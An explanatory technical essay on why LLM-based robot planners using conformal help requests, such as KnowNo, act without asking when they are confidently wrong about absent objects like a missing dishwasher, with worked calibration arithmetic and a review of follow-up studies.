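# Why confidently hallucinated objects do not trigger help requests in robot planners

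## How a robot planner decides whether to ask for help

A robot planner is software that turns an instruction such as "clear the table" into a sequence of steps that a robot can carry out. Classical planners rely on descriptions of objects and actions that engineers write in advance, which limits them to the places and tasks the engineers had in mind. Since about 2022, many research groups have instead used a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word. Some use a vision-language model, which also takes in camera images. These models can handle requests that no engineer foresaw, and they have broad everyday knowledge of things like kitchens, offices and cutlery.

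Robot planners can produce wrong steps that look reasonable. A common safeguard is the help request, a question the robot asks a person before acting when the planner's output leaves no single clear step. Help requests work well for vague instructions, but they can fail completely when the planner builds a step around an object that one would expect to find in the room but that isn't there, because the planner may give that step as much confidence as a correct one. Why this happens depends on where the confidence comes from and how the robot uses it.

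### From an instruction to a step or a question

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, gave the approach its best-known form, a system by the name of KnowNo. In their standard example a robot in an office kitchen hears "place the bowl in the microwave" while two bowls stand on the counter, one plastic and one metal. KnowNo works through it like this:

1. An object detector examines the counter, and the system writes the objects it finds into a short text. This text, the scene description, goes to the planner together with the instruction and a few solved examples from other scenes.
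2. The planner writes four candidate next steps, labelled A to D. The system adds a fifth option, E, for "an option not listed here".
3. The system asks the planner which letter is correct and records the probability that the model gives to each one. These numbers are the confidence scores.
4. Every option whose score passes a threshold goes into the prediction set.
5. If the set holds exactly one step, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it sends a help request, and the person picks a step from the set or stops the robot.

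If the plastic bowl scores 0.48, the metal bowl scores 0.41 and the threshold is 0.2, both options pass and the robot asks which bowl the person means. If the instruction had said "the plastic bowl", that option might have scored 0.95 and been the only one to pass, so the robot would have gone ahead. Ren and colleagues set the threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past cases with known answers to limit how often the right step is missing from the options that pass.

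Scoring full sentences instead of letters would cause two problems. A language model builds a sentence word by word, and the probability of the sentence is the product of the probabilities of its parts, so longer wordings tend to score lower whatever their merit. Different wordings of the same action also split the probability between them, as with "open the top drawer and put the sponge in it" and "put the sponge in the top drawer by first opening it". Single letters remove the length problem, and asking the planner for four options that differ in meaning removes most of the wording problem.

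Other systems use the same basic design with different components. The review *Large language model-based task planning for service robots* (2025) describes a method by Park and colleagues that compares one uncertainty estimate per command with a preset threshold. If the comparison classifies the command as uncertain, the language model writes a question. In *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation*, Yin, Bai and colleagues (2025) compute an uncertainty score after the planner has written its plan and use it to choose between proceeding, halting and asking for help.

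### Where the confidence score comes from

KnowNo uses the probability the model assigns to each listed option. This takes little extra computation because the model calculates these probabilities anyway, but it requires access to them, which companies often withhold. The probabilities can also reflect factors unrelated to the task. For example, Ren and colleagues found that GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, was biased towards the letters D and E and away from A and B.

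Measuring agreement among repeated samples does not require access to those numbers. The system asks the model the same question many times and counts the answers. Ren and colleagues ran the planner 20 times per scene, changing the solved examples in the prompt each time, and used each option's share of the votes as its score. This took 20 times the computation, and in some scenes the correct option scored zero because none of the 20 runs chose it. Park, Lim and colleagues (2023) warn in *CLARA* that plain resampling may give too little variety in the uncertain cases where variety matters. Agreement will be high if training pushes a model strongly towards one answer, whether or not that answer is true.

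A system can also prompt the model to state its confidence. In the simplest version, the planner ends its output with "Certain" or "Uncertain", and the robot asks for help if the label is "Uncertain". Because there are only two labels, the user cannot set a target such as 95 percent reliability. Other systems prompt the model for a percentage.

None of these confidence scores tracks success closely. Yin and colleagues compared several on kitchen tasks modelled on those of KnowNo, with Meta's Llama-3.3-70B as the planner. They measured the rank correlation between confidence and success, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that higher confidence always goes with more success. The probability of the top option reached 0.336 and plainly stated confidence 0.221. On simpler tabletop tasks with a smaller Llama model, the order reversed, to 0.302 for the top option's probability and 0.328 for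 stated confidence, so neither is reliably better. In the kitchen test, Yin and colleagues also asked the language model whether the instruction was ambiguous. That yes-or-no answer alone correlated with success at 0.433, higher than any ready-made confidence score. This suggests that many failures in the test came from vague instructions, so a score can do fairly well there and still be no use for detecting missing objects.

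### How a missing dishwasher gets into a plan

*HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), a study of planners whose instructions do not match their surroundings, gives an example used from here on. Someone tells a robot to "put the knives in the dishwasher" in a kitchen that has no dishwasher. The planner may write a plan that uses one anyway, and the robot might then leave sharp knives in an empty cabinet or try to press buttons on a bare wall. The dishwasher is a hallucinated object because the plan treats it as present when it is not in the scene. Such an object can enter the plan at three places.

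The instruction may name an object that is not in the scene. For example, a visitor may assume that the kitchen has a dishwasher, or the owner may forget that it is out for repair. The planner could detect the contradiction, because it receives both the instruction and a scene description that lists only a counter, a sink and a drawer. Language models often follow the instruction anyway. When Chakraborty and colleagues added a refrigerator to the wording of a clothes-washing task, a model included the refrigerator in its goals, though the scene contained none.

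The planner may add an object that the person never mentioned. If the person says only "clean the knives", a model trained on many descriptions of kitchens with dishwashers has a prior, an expectation it holds before looking at the scene, that can fill the gap between a loose instruction and a concrete plan. Chakraborty and colleagues saw more hallucinated objects in tasks with larger gaps, such as "write an email", where the model has to infer that it needs a computer and a keyboard. When both the washing machine and the soap were missing from a laundry scene, models tended to add the machine but leave out the soap, which Chakraborty and colleagues attributed to how often things occur together in training data. The planner may add a dishwasher for the same reason, since a dishwasher is about as typical of a kitchen as a washing machine is of laundry.

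Perception may report the scene wrongly. For example, the detector may mistake a steel-fronted cabinet for a dishwasher, so that "dishwasher" appears in the scene description. The planner then makes no mistake given its input, and its plan agrees with the description. Ren and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work, because their guarantee assumes that the objects in the text input are really there. Part of the problem is that a plain list of object names leaves out any doubt the detector had. The system in *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) keeps some of that doubt by storing an obstacle probability with each detected object in the map that its planner reads. A correct description can also go out of date, sometimes because the robot itself has moved objects. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026), a dissertation on verifiable robots, treats whether the robot's internal world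 still matches reality as a separate question from whether the robot understood the request.

### Sure or unsure, right or wrong

There are four cases, depending on whether the planner's preferred step is right and whether the confidence scores single it out.

| | Scores leave no single step | Scores leave one step |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred step is right | Robot asks; the person loses a moment | Robot acts and succeeds |
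| Preferred step is wrong | Robot asks; the person can correct it | Robot acts and fails without asking |

The bottom right cell is a silent failure, in which the robot carries out a wrong step without asking for help. The robot asks for help only in the middle column. Moving the threshold shifts cases from one column to the other, but the decision depends only on the score, so right and wrong steps with the same score move together. If the planner gives "open the dishwasher" a score of 0.9 in a kitchen without a dishwasher, the case falls in the bottom right cell. A better-phrased question or a more patient user would not help, because the robot never asks.

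In *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success*, Terashima, Yano and colleagues (2026) tested a robot waiter in a mock restaurant. It delivered the right items in 21 of 38 tasks, and failed mainly because it misheard orders or mistook wrong objects for the right ones. Terashima and colleagues argue that a robot cannot ask for help with a failure it cannot recognise. They then gave customers a tablet with a single "stop" button, and 43 of 50 tasks succeeded.

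The button accounts for only part of the improvement. Without it, 35 of the 50 tasks would still have succeeded, which is 70 percent, compared with 55 percent in the earlier run with different participants. The other 15 tasks went wrong at some point, and customers, who were standing close by and watching, used the button to rescue 8 of them. Some customers did not notice the failure, and a person in the next room would presumably have caught fewer.

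Even when a planner registers that an object is missing, asking which option to choose is often the wrong response. *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning* (Sobczak, Keleşoğlu and Nowak, 2026) tests this difference with 206 navigation instructions for one apartment. The robot should ask for clarification when told "Go to the chair", because the apartment has more than one, and refuse when told "Go to the piano", because there isn't one. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini as the planner and the map of the apartment pasted into its prompt, the planner refused 67.5 percent of the 40 instructions that involved absent things. A planner that could look up objects in the map with software tools refused 92.5 percent. On the 41 ambiguous instructions, however, the tool-using planner asked for clarification only 58.5 percent of the time, against 78.0 percent for the one with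 the map in its prompt. Using tools thus improved refusal but coincided with a decline in asking for clarification, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a single measure of doubt covers both. The test assumes the map is correct, though, so it would not catch a dishwasher that the robot's perception system had hallucinated and added to the map.

### Calibration and AUROC

Researchers judge confidence scores in two main ways, and both show why better scores might not empty the bottom right cell.

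Calibration is the agreement between confidence and the actual rate of being right. Take 100 kitchens in which the planner gives its preferred step a score of 0.9. If the step is right in 90 of them, the score is perfectly calibrated, and the step is wrong in the other 10. Now set the threshold at 0.8. The preferred step passes every time, and no rival can pass, because the rivals share only 0.1 between them. The robot acts 100 times, never asks, and commits 10 silent failures. Any threshold above 0.1 and up to 0.9 gives the same result. Above 0.9 nothing passes, and the robot asks in all 100 kitchens, 90 of them needlessly. (Below 0.1 a rival may get in and trigger a question, but which kitchens that happens in depends on how the leftover 0.1 divides among the rivals.)

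Calibration is a property of a set of cases, not of a single case. Suppose 90 of 100 kitchens have a dishwasher, and a planner ignores the scene description and gives "open the dishwasher" a score of 0.9 in every kitchen. The planner is perfectly calibrated, but its score doesn't indicate whether the robot's current kitchen has a dishwasher, and all 10 errors occur in the kitchens without one.

This planner's flaw shows up in its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a score ranks a random wrong answer as more doubtful than a random right one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. This planner gives every kitchen the same score, so every comparison is a tie and its AUROC is 0.5.

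A planner's confidence scores can have a decent AUROC even when one of its errors is highly confident. Suppose it produces eight plans. Four are right, with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and four are wrong, with scores of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and, for the dishwasher plan, 0.95. There are 16 ways to pair a wrong plan with a right one. The wrong plan scores lower than the right one in all 12 pairs involving the three low-scoring errors and in none of the 4 involving the dishwasher, so the AUROC is 12/16, or 0.75. If the robot asks for help whenever the top score falls below 0.55, it catches three of the four errors without asking about any correct plan. To catch the dishwasher error too, it would have to ask about all eight plans.

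Measured values fall in this range or below it. Yu, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty in Action*, had models play the video game Minecraft and state in words how confident they were. GPT-4V, OpenAI's 2023 vision-language model, had an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.27 and an AUROC of 0.69. Asking it to reason step by step first narrowed the gap to 0.16 and raised the AUROC to 0.83. MineLLM, a model made for the game, had a gap of 0.49 and an AUROC of 0.53, barely above chance. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, also found calibration problems in robot models that skip the written plan and turn camera images and instructions directly into motor commands. The Minecraft figures come from only 30 tasks and combine all kinds of failure, so even with an AUROC of 0.83 it is unclear whether the remaining errors are spread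 across the confidence range or concentrated at the top, like the dishwasher.

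## KnowNo: asking for help with a statistical guarantee

Before 2023, some language-model planners never asked for clarification, and others asked because their prompts contained examples of when to do so. KnowNo instead lets the user pick a success rate, such as 85 percent, and uses conformal prediction to set a threshold for the confidence scores so that the robot reaches that rate while asking as little as possible. Ren and colleagues, from Princeton University and Google DeepMind, presented it at the 2023 Conference on Robot Learning. As far as they knew, nobody had used conformal prediction for planning with language before. Many later systems keep KnowNo's rule of acting when one option passes the threshold and asking when several do, and change only how the scores are computed.

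### Setting the threshold from 400 scenarios

A scenario consists of an environment, an instruction and the goal the person has in mind, which the instruction may express badly. For each experiment, Ren and colleagues defined a pool of possible scenarios, drew 400 at random and had the planner write options for each one. They then marked the correct option, which took about an hour and a half for one-step tasks and four hours for tasks with several steps.

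For each of these 400 calibration scenarios, the method computes a nonconformity score κ, which is high when the planner gave little probability to the right answer:

κ = 1 − (confidence score of the correct option)

Let N be the number of calibration scenarios and ε the failure rate that the user accepts. The method sorts the N values of κ from lowest to highest and picks the value at position

⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

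where the brackets mean rounding up. Call this value q̂. In a new scenario, an option enters the prediction set if its confidence score is at least 1 − q̂. The coverage guarantee is then

P(the prediction set contains the correct option) ≥ 1 − ε

With N = 400 and ε = 0.15, the position is 340.85, which rounds up to 341, so q̂ is the 341st value. If that value is 0.8, the threshold is 0.2, as in the two-bowl example.

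This works because, if the new scenario comes from the same pool as the 400, its κ is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in a ranking of all 401 values. Nobody can compute that κ, because the right answer hasn't been marked, but the chance that it lands in the lowest 341 places is 341/401, a little over 0.85. Whenever it does, the correct option passes the threshold. The argument doesn't require a score of 0.2 to mean a 20 percent chance of being right.

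The 85 percent is an average over all possible calibration sets, but a real robot has only one, and coverage with that set may be lower. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate so that coverage for the particular set reaches the target with 99 percent probability. Coverage for a given set follows a Beta distribution, so they lower the failure rate used in calibration until the first percentile of that distribution reaches the target. With 400 scenarios and a target of 85 percent, this means calibrating for about 89 percent, which moves q̂ from the 341st value to the 357th.

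If the set contains the correct option, the robot either carries it out because it is the only option, or asks the person, who picks it. In theory, the robot therefore fails only when the set lacks the correct option, so coverage translates into task success. If the planner's scores match the true probabilities, the sets also have the smallest average size possible for that coverage. Inaccurate scores can change how many questions the robot asks, but not the coverage.

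### The option that is not on the list

The planner writes only four options, and all four may be wrong. The system therefore adds a fifth, "an option not listed here", which is correct whenever the other four are wrong. Without it, no threshold could produce a set containing the right answer in those scenes, and the guarantee would fail there. If the fifth option is in the set and is correct, the person tells the robot what to do instead. The system shuffles the five options before it asks for a letter, so this option doesn't always come last.

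If a robot is told to put knives in a dishwasher that isn't there, the planner could easily write four options that all involve the dishwasher, and the fifth option may then be the only sensible one. But the same planner also scores the fifth option, which enters the prediction set only if its probability is high enough.

KnowNo has no step that removes options that involve objects missing from the scene. One of the sample scenes that Ren and colleagues put in the prompt has bottled water, jalapeno chips and rice chips on the counter, but one of its four options is to pick up the kettle chips. A wrong option like this does no harm as long as the scoring step gives it a low score.

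### Tasks with several steps

What the robot sees at step three depends on what it did at step two, so the steps of a plan are not independent draws from a pool and the ranking argument doesn't apply to them one by one. Ren and colleagues calibrate on whole sequences instead. The score of a sequence is the lowest score that the planner gave to the correct option at any step:

score of the sequence = min over steps t of (confidence score of the correct option at step t)

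If the planner gives the correct steps of a three-step plan scores of 0.9, 0.35 and 0.7, the sequence scores 0.35, the lowest of the three. KnowNo computes a threshold q̂ from 400 such sequence scores and applies it to each step as it comes. The robot doesn't need to see the whole sequence in advance, because the lowest score passes the threshold exactly when all the scores do. With ε at 0.25, the prediction set will contain the correct option at every step in at least 75 percent of tasks.

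The calibration sequences assume that the robot did the right thing at each earlier step. This is harmless as long as the sets contain the right options, because the robot or the person then picks them and the task stays on the path that calibration covered. The robot asks more questions on longer tasks. The minimum score over ten steps tends to be lower than the minimum over three, so longer tasks lower the threshold and let more options into the sets.

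Sometimes more than one option is acceptable, as when a person wants a soda and would take either a Coke or a Sprite. The method then calibrates on the acceptable option with the highest score, and the prediction set has to contain at least that one.

### The experiments

The first test used a simulated arm that moved coloured blocks and bowls on a table, with three kinds of vague instruction and 200 trials per method for each kind. KnowNo came closest overall to the target success rate of 85 percent. It was mainly compared with Simple Set, which uses the same scores but adds options from the highest score down until the total exceeds the target. At the same success rate, KnowNo asked for help less often than Simple Set, by as much as 24 percent at some success levels. KnowNo asked in 18 percent of scenes when the wording was merely odd, such as "receptacle" for a bowl, in 69 percent when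 the position was vague, and in 79 percent when the number was vague.

Ren and colleagues then tested the methods on two physical robots. The first, a common industrial arm called the UR5, sorted toy food onto two plates according to a simulated person's likes and dislikes, though the prompt included only some of them. Each trial used three items from a collection of 28, and KnowNo and Simple Set had 50 trials each. The second, a wheeled robot with an arm, worked at an office kitchen counter, fetching snacks and drinks or putting them in drawers and bins. To make the comparison fair, the researchers tuned Simple Set in simulation to match KnowNo's plan success, then compared how much help each method needed. In the table, plan success means that the chosen steps were right, and task success means that the robot also successfully carried them out.

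| | Plan success | Task success | Average options in the set | Help rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, KnowNo (target 0.75) | 0.76 | 0.74 | 1.72 | 0.58 of steps |
| Sorting, Simple Set | 0.76 | 0.72 | 2.04 | 0.72 of steps |
| Sorting, no help | 0.41 | 0.38 | – | 0 |
| Kitchen, KnowNo (target 0.85) | 0.87 | 0.76 | 2.22 | 0.67 |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | 0.87 | 0.75 | 2.38 | 0.81 |
| Kitchen, no help | 0.62 | 0.51 | – | 0 |

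Help raised success rates substantially, and KnowNo matched Simple Set's success with fewer questions. The saving looks smaller when counted by whole sorting tasks, since KnowNo asked at least one question in 92 percent of them and Simple Set did in all of them. In the kitchen, the success rate fell from 0.87 for plans to 0.76 for completed tasks, mostly because the robot's movements worked about 86 percent of the time.

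Across these tests and a smaller one with a two-armed robot, nearly all the doubt was about what the person meant:

- which object an unusual word refers to ("navy" for blue, "square object" for a block)
- how many objects "a few" or "a handful" is
- where exactly "next to the bowl" is, or which of two drawers "the drawer" is
- what the person likes to eat
- what "it" refers to, when an apple and a bottle of water stand on the counter and one of them is rotten
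- which bowl is safe in a microwave
- which arm should pass an object to a person whose position the instruction leaves out

In every one of these the right object is in the scene, and no instruction type covers a request for something missing. The experiments also minimized perception errors. In the sorting task, the object detector confused dark items such as peanut butter and a meat patty, so Ren and colleagues did not put those items in the same scene. That was reasonable for a test of ambiguity, but it means the success rates were measured with a planner whose scene description was nearly always right.

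Ren and colleagues cite earlier planners that referred to objects not in the scene, and hypothesise that modelling the planner's uncertainty with prediction sets can reduce this kind of hallucination. None of their experiments tests this directly.

One of their published examples suggests how KnowNo might fail. A Sprite, a bag of kettle chips and a Coke are on the counter, and the person asks the robot to put the soda in the drawer. There are two sodas and two drawers, so the request has four possible readings. KnowNo's prediction set contained only the Coke in the top drawer, so the robot would have acted without asking. This counted as a success because the person happened to mean that. Ren and colleagues attribute the choice to the language model's bias towards top drawers. That bias kept the robot from asking about a clearly ambiguous request, and a prior that kitchens have dishwashers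 could also keep it from asking for help.

### What the guarantee needs

KnowNo's guarantee does not require accurate confidence. When Ren and colleagues swapped in GPT-3.5, which is biased towards certain option letters, plan success in the kitchen was still 0.87 against a target of 0.85, but the help rate rose to 0.86. When a model scores options badly, the correct options in the calibration set get low scores. This lowers the threshold, so more options pass it and the robot asks for help more often.

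A planner that is usually confident and wrong can still satisfy the guarantee by asking for help at every step, but this makes it useless. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) used Gemma3-1B, a small Google model, to steer an agent through a grid world with six possible moves. Before any extra training, the model gave a wrong move a high score in every validation question. Calibration therefore put all six moves into every prediction set, so the agent asked for help at every step and coverage was 100 percent, above the target of 95. However, it takes many confident errors in the calibration set to move the threshold this far. A few rare ones, such as an occasional hallucinated dishwasher, can fall within the allowed error rate ε and leave the threshold unchanged.

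The guarantee requires calibration scenarios that resemble the ones the robot meets later. For home robots, Ren and colleagues imagine collecting them with the user, who would reveal what they meant each time. In tests where the scenarios differed, coverage fell slightly or not at all. Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024), in *Introspective Planning*, tried KnowNo on 100 scenes with new objects and instructions. Against a target of 85 percent, it reached 85 percent with GPT-4 and 80 percent with GPT-3.5. When Wang and colleagues took their trained model from keys and boxes to a smaller grid with traffic cones and fire hydrants, coverage stayed above the target over 80 scenarios. The new objects in these tests were present in the scene, unlike hallucinated ones. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, adds that the assumption behind the ranking argument is less plausible for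 tasks that unfold over many steps.

KnowNo also assumes that the person answers correctly, choosing the right option if it is in the set and stopping the robot if it is not. It gives people no way to volunteer facts about the scene, so someone who notices that the robot has mistaken a cabinet for a dishwasher cannot directly correct its scene description.

Ren and colleagues call one assumption their primary limitation: the text that the planner reads must describe the objects fully and correctly, and the robot must be able to carry out the chosen steps. The kitchen robot lost its 11 points because the second part failed. The first part matters because the "correct option" in the coverage formula is correct relative to the text. If the detector has reported the steel-fronted cabinet as a dishwasher, coverage can hold while the robot pulls at a cabinet door. Ren and colleagues hoped to include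 the perception system's uncertainty in the calibration in later work.

### Asking too much and asking too little

Most later methods kept these assumptions and tried to reduce the number of questions. Introspective planning, the method of Liang and colleagues, adds a reasoning step but keeps the same calibration. It uses a library of 400 example tasks. For each one, people supply the valid options and the language model explains why they are valid. When given a new instruction, the system adds the three examples with the most similar wording to the prompt, and the planner reasons about its options before scoring them.

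Liang and colleagues also measured two errors that the overall success rate does not show. The over-ask rate is the share of clear instructions about which the robot asks anyway. The over-step rate measures silent failure, as the share of the robot's decisions made without asking that are wrong. On 200 kitchen tasks with extra safety hazards, using GPT-4 and a target of 85 percent, KnowNo's prediction sets contained the right option 84.5 percent of the time. Its over-ask rate was 51.3 percent and its over-step rate 35.3 percent. KnowNo acted without asking in only about a fifth of the tasks, so it made roughly 8 silent errors per 100 tasks. Coverage depends only on how many sets lack the right option, not on which tasks those sets belong to, so a robot can meet its target while asking about clear requests and acting on unclear ones.

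Introspective planning reduced the over-ask rate to 6.4 percent and the over-step rate to 21.6 percent, with 87.5 percent success. When Liang and colleagues dropped the conformal step and let the planner name the valid options directly, the over-ask rate fell to 0, the over-step rate fell to 3.8 percent, and success rose to 96.5 percent. Some of that gap is by design, since the conformal version aims for only 85 percent success, but the guarantee still comes with more of both kinds of error. They also warn that their method cannot tell different types of uncertainty apart, which they think is a concern for safety-critical systems.

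CoFineLLM changes the model instead of the prompt. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma3-1B with a penalty that applies when the prediction set contains a wrong move alongside the right one. Ordinary fine-tuning, which only rewards the right move, cut the help rate from 100 percent to 12.7 percent. Adding the penalty cut it to 9.7 percent and raised the share of missions that the agent finished without any question from 41.2 to 49.8 percent. Coverage was 98.7 percent with or without the penalty. In these tests, a program listed the objects around the agent, so the text input was guaranteed to be correct.

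Members of the CoFineLLM team had earlier tried to make the planner's questions easier. *Conformal Temporal Logic Planning using Large Language Models* (2023) describes a planner that splits a mission into small tasks before the language model sees it. In its developers' own comparison, using Meta's Llama 2-13b, KnowNo asked for help 81 percent of the time at a target of 90 percent and 87 percent of the time at a target of 95, much more often than the new planner. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (2024) extends the approach to teams of robots in simulated homes. There too, help requests rose with the target. With Llama 3-8b, they went from 8.9 percent of decisions at a target of 90 to 15.6 percent at 95.

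A few systems kept the prediction set and changed what happens when it has several members. According to *CovNav* (2026), a paper on robot navigation, Ren and colleagues later used the size of the set to decide whether a robot should explore more before answering a question about its surroundings. CovNav uses conformal prediction to switch between a quick answer from the language model and a slower one with more reasoning. Both the extra exploration and the extra reasoning depend on the planner's scores, so a confident planner triggers neither.

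The broadest independent test found the opposite fault to the one Liang and colleagues stressed. For *AmbiK*, Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,000 pairs of kitchen instructions, each with a clear version and an ambiguous one. For example, the clear version might ask for coffee to be poured into "a ceramic mug" and the ambiguous one into "a mug" when there are also glass mugs. They tested KnowNo and two other conformal methods: LAP, which also checks whether the objects in an option are present, and LofreeCP, which uses repeated samples instead of the model's probabilities. They ran the tests with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two small Llama models, using 100 examples for calibration and 800 for testing.

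Most of the methods rarely asked for help, and typically a method either never asked or always did, whatever the instruction. Ivanova and colleagues think the likely reason is that the models, especially GPT, scored the top option far above the rest, so only that option entered the prediction set. A plain "Certain" or "Uncertain" label, with no calibration, was more accurate than the conformal methods in most cases. The paper is inconsistent about how often the prediction set was larger for the ambiguous version of a pair. In the text, the figure is below 10 percent for every method except LofreeCP, but in the table, KnowNo's figure ranges from 1 to 40 percent depending on the model. Either way, KnowNo mostly failed to distinguish the two versions.

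This result doesn't refute the coverage guarantee, because the test used a quarter of the calibration data and scored the prediction sets by looking for keywords from the person's intended action, which probably gives no credit to "an option not listed here". Ivanova and colleagues also reran KnowNo on its own kitchen tasks with GPT-3.5. They got a help rate of 0.80 and a success rate of 0.79, which they consider consistent with the original results. They suspect that KnowNo did well there because the tasks are short and uniform, with three or four objects in the scene, whereas their own kitchens contain many more objects.

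Their 1,000 kitchen scenes also all contain a fridge, an oven, a table, a microwave, a sink, a kettle and a dishwasher, and they threw out generated instructions that contained hallucinations. A planner that assumes there is a dishwasher without reading the scene description would never be wrong about it on this test.

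## A worked example: a task that names a missing dishwasher

Suppose a robot uses KnowNo's rule in a kitchen without a dishwasher, and someone tells it to "put the knives in the dishwasher". The scene description is accurate and lists a counter, a sink and a drawer. The planner's four candidate steps all involve the dishwasher, so the fifth option, "an option not listed here", is the correct one.

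Suppose the planner gives 0.95 to "open the dishwasher and put the knives in it", 0.02 to "an option not listed here" and 0.01 to each of the other three options. The robot asks for help if the threshold is 0.02 or lower, and goes ahead if it is above 0.02 and no higher than 0.95. All the numbers in this example are illustrative, including the share of tasks that name a missing object. HEAL measured how often planners really use such objects.

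For simplicity, this example uses 100 calibration scenarios, a permitted failure rate of 15 percent and no finite-sample correction. It also assumes that every scenario with a missing object has the same scores as the dishwasher scenario. The dishwasher scenario's κ is 1 − 0.02, or 0.98, and the threshold is 1 minus the 85th lowest of the 100 κ values.

### One task in ten names a missing object

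Here is one possible mix of 100 tasks, with a threshold of 0.2:

| Tasks | Score of the correct option | Options that pass | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 with a clear instruction | 0.95 | The correct one | Robot acts and succeeds |
| 40 with an ambiguous instruction | 0.2 to 0.5 | The correct one and a rival | Robot asks and succeeds |
| 5 with an ambiguous instruction that the planner misreads | 0.1 | One wrong option | Robot acts and fails |
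| 10 with a missing object | 0.02 | One wrong option | Robot acts and fails |

The threshold is 0.2 because that is the score of the correct option in the 85th of the 100 scenarios, ranked from lowest κ to highest. That scenario is ambiguous, and its κ is 0.8. The five misread scenarios take places 86 to 90, and the ten with a missing object take places 91 to 100.

In the kitchen without a dishwasher, only the option scored 0.95 passes the 0.2 threshold, so the robot sets off to open a dishwasher that isn't there. It makes the same mistake in all ten tasks with a missing object and never asks for help. Its success rate is still 85 percent, exactly the target, because the rule allows 15 failures in 100 tasks and the missing objects account for ten of them.

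Putting the finite-sample correction back usually doesn't help. With 400 calibration scenarios, KnowNo sets its threshold at the 357th value. Forty scenarios with a missing object would rank 361st to 400th, so the threshold would still come from an ordinary scenario. Changing that would take at least 44 missing-object scenarios, which roughly a quarter of random draws would contain.

### Errors among the actions taken without asking

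The 85 percent target covers all tasks, including those in which a person supplied the answer. In the example, the robot asked for help in 40 tasks and succeeded in all of them. It acted without asking in the other 60 and failed in 15 of those, a failure rate of 25 percent.

Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, derive this error rate for tasks with only two possible answers. A prediction set with both answers is always right and an empty set is always wrong, so the remaining errors must all fall among the single-answer sets:

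error rate among single-option sets = (ε − share of empty sets) / share of single-option sets

Here ε is the permitted failure rate. With no empty sets, the formula gives 0.15/0.60, or 25 percent. They proved it for two answers, but KnowNo has five options, so a set with two or three options can also lack the right one. For KnowNo, the formula therefore gives an upper limit, which the robot reaches only if all its errors are silent, as they are here.

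The same arithmetic gives an upper bound on how often KnowNo's plans were wrong when the robot didn't ask for help. In the office kitchen, Ren and colleagues reported correct plans in 87 percent of cases and help requests in 67 percent. If the robot didn't ask for help in any of the cases where its plan was wrong, then 13 of every 33 plans made without help were wrong, or 39 percent. The true share could be much lower, since some failures may have happened after the robot asked for help.

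Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues point out that a user can estimate the rate from the sizes of the prediction sets, without knowing any right answers. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recommends measuring coverage separately for sets of each size, which does require the right answers. In the example, coverage is 100 percent for sets with several options and 75 percent for sets with one.

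Ren and colleagues suggested that later work could reduce questions by producing as many single-option sets as possible. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) presents a general method that does roughly this, balancing the number of single-option sets against average set size while keeping the same coverage. Suppose it raised the number of actions the robot takes without asking in the example from 60 to 80. The share of wrong ones would fall from 25 to 19 percent, but the robot would still fail without asking for help in 15 tasks.

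A designer could instead limit errors among the actions the robot takes without asking. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) develops prediction sets that keep their coverage among cases a rule selects, and "the robot acts without asking" is such a rule. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that either answer a question or abstain. It starts from an existing method that picks a threshold for answering so that the error rate among answered questions stays within a set limit.

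Such a limit would make the robot safer but could stop it from ever acting on its own. Suppose the robot acts only when its top option scores at least 0.95. It would then act on the 45 clear tasks and the 10 with a missing object, and it would get those 10 wrong. That is an error rate of 18 percent, still over a budget of 15 percent. A higher threshold would rule out every action, and a lower one would add ambiguous tasks, where the top option is often wrong. So the robot would have to ask for help every time.

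### One task in five names a missing object

Now suppose 20 of the 100 scenarios name something absent, in calibration and in use. These 20 rank 81st to 100th, so the 85th value is 0.98 and the threshold drops to 0.02. In the dishwasher kitchen, both "open the dishwasher" and "an option not listed here" now pass, so the robot asks for help.

In some of their experiments, Ren and colleagues had the language model turn the prediction set into an ordinary question. Here the question might be "Should I put the knives in the dishwasher, or would you like something else?" It only helps if the person knows that the kitchen has no dishwasher, and whoever gave the instruction may wrongly believe it has one. The assumption that people answer correctly is easier to accept for "which bowl?" than for an object they have just asked the robot to use.

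The 0.02 threshold also applies to every other task. The robot now acts alone only if each of the other four options scores below 0.02, which requires a top score above 0.92. Even when a clear instruction gives the right step a score of 0.95, the other options share the remaining 0.05, and a single one scoring 0.03 is enough to trigger a question. If most clear tasks have such an option, the robot asks for help in nearly every task. It then almost always succeeds, far exceeding its 85 percent target, but a person has to approve almost every step.

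The change in behaviour is abrupt. With 15 missing-object scenarios in the calibration set, the 85th-ranked scenario is still an ordinary one, and the robot doesn't ask about missing objects. With 16, the threshold falls to 0.02 and it asks about nearly everything. In general, the robot never asks about missing objects if their share of scenarios is at most ε, and it asks almost everywhere if the share is higher. Changing ε only moves the switching point. Ren and colleagues varied ε from 0.25 down to 0.01 in simulation, and even at 0.01 the rule could miss any kind of confident error that made up less than 1 percent of scenarios.

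A real planner's scores would vary more than this. In some kitchens without a dishwasher, it might give "an option not listed here" 0.3, and the robot would ask for help with either threshold. The result therefore depends on the share of scenarios where the planner is confidently wrong, and the switch would be more gradual.

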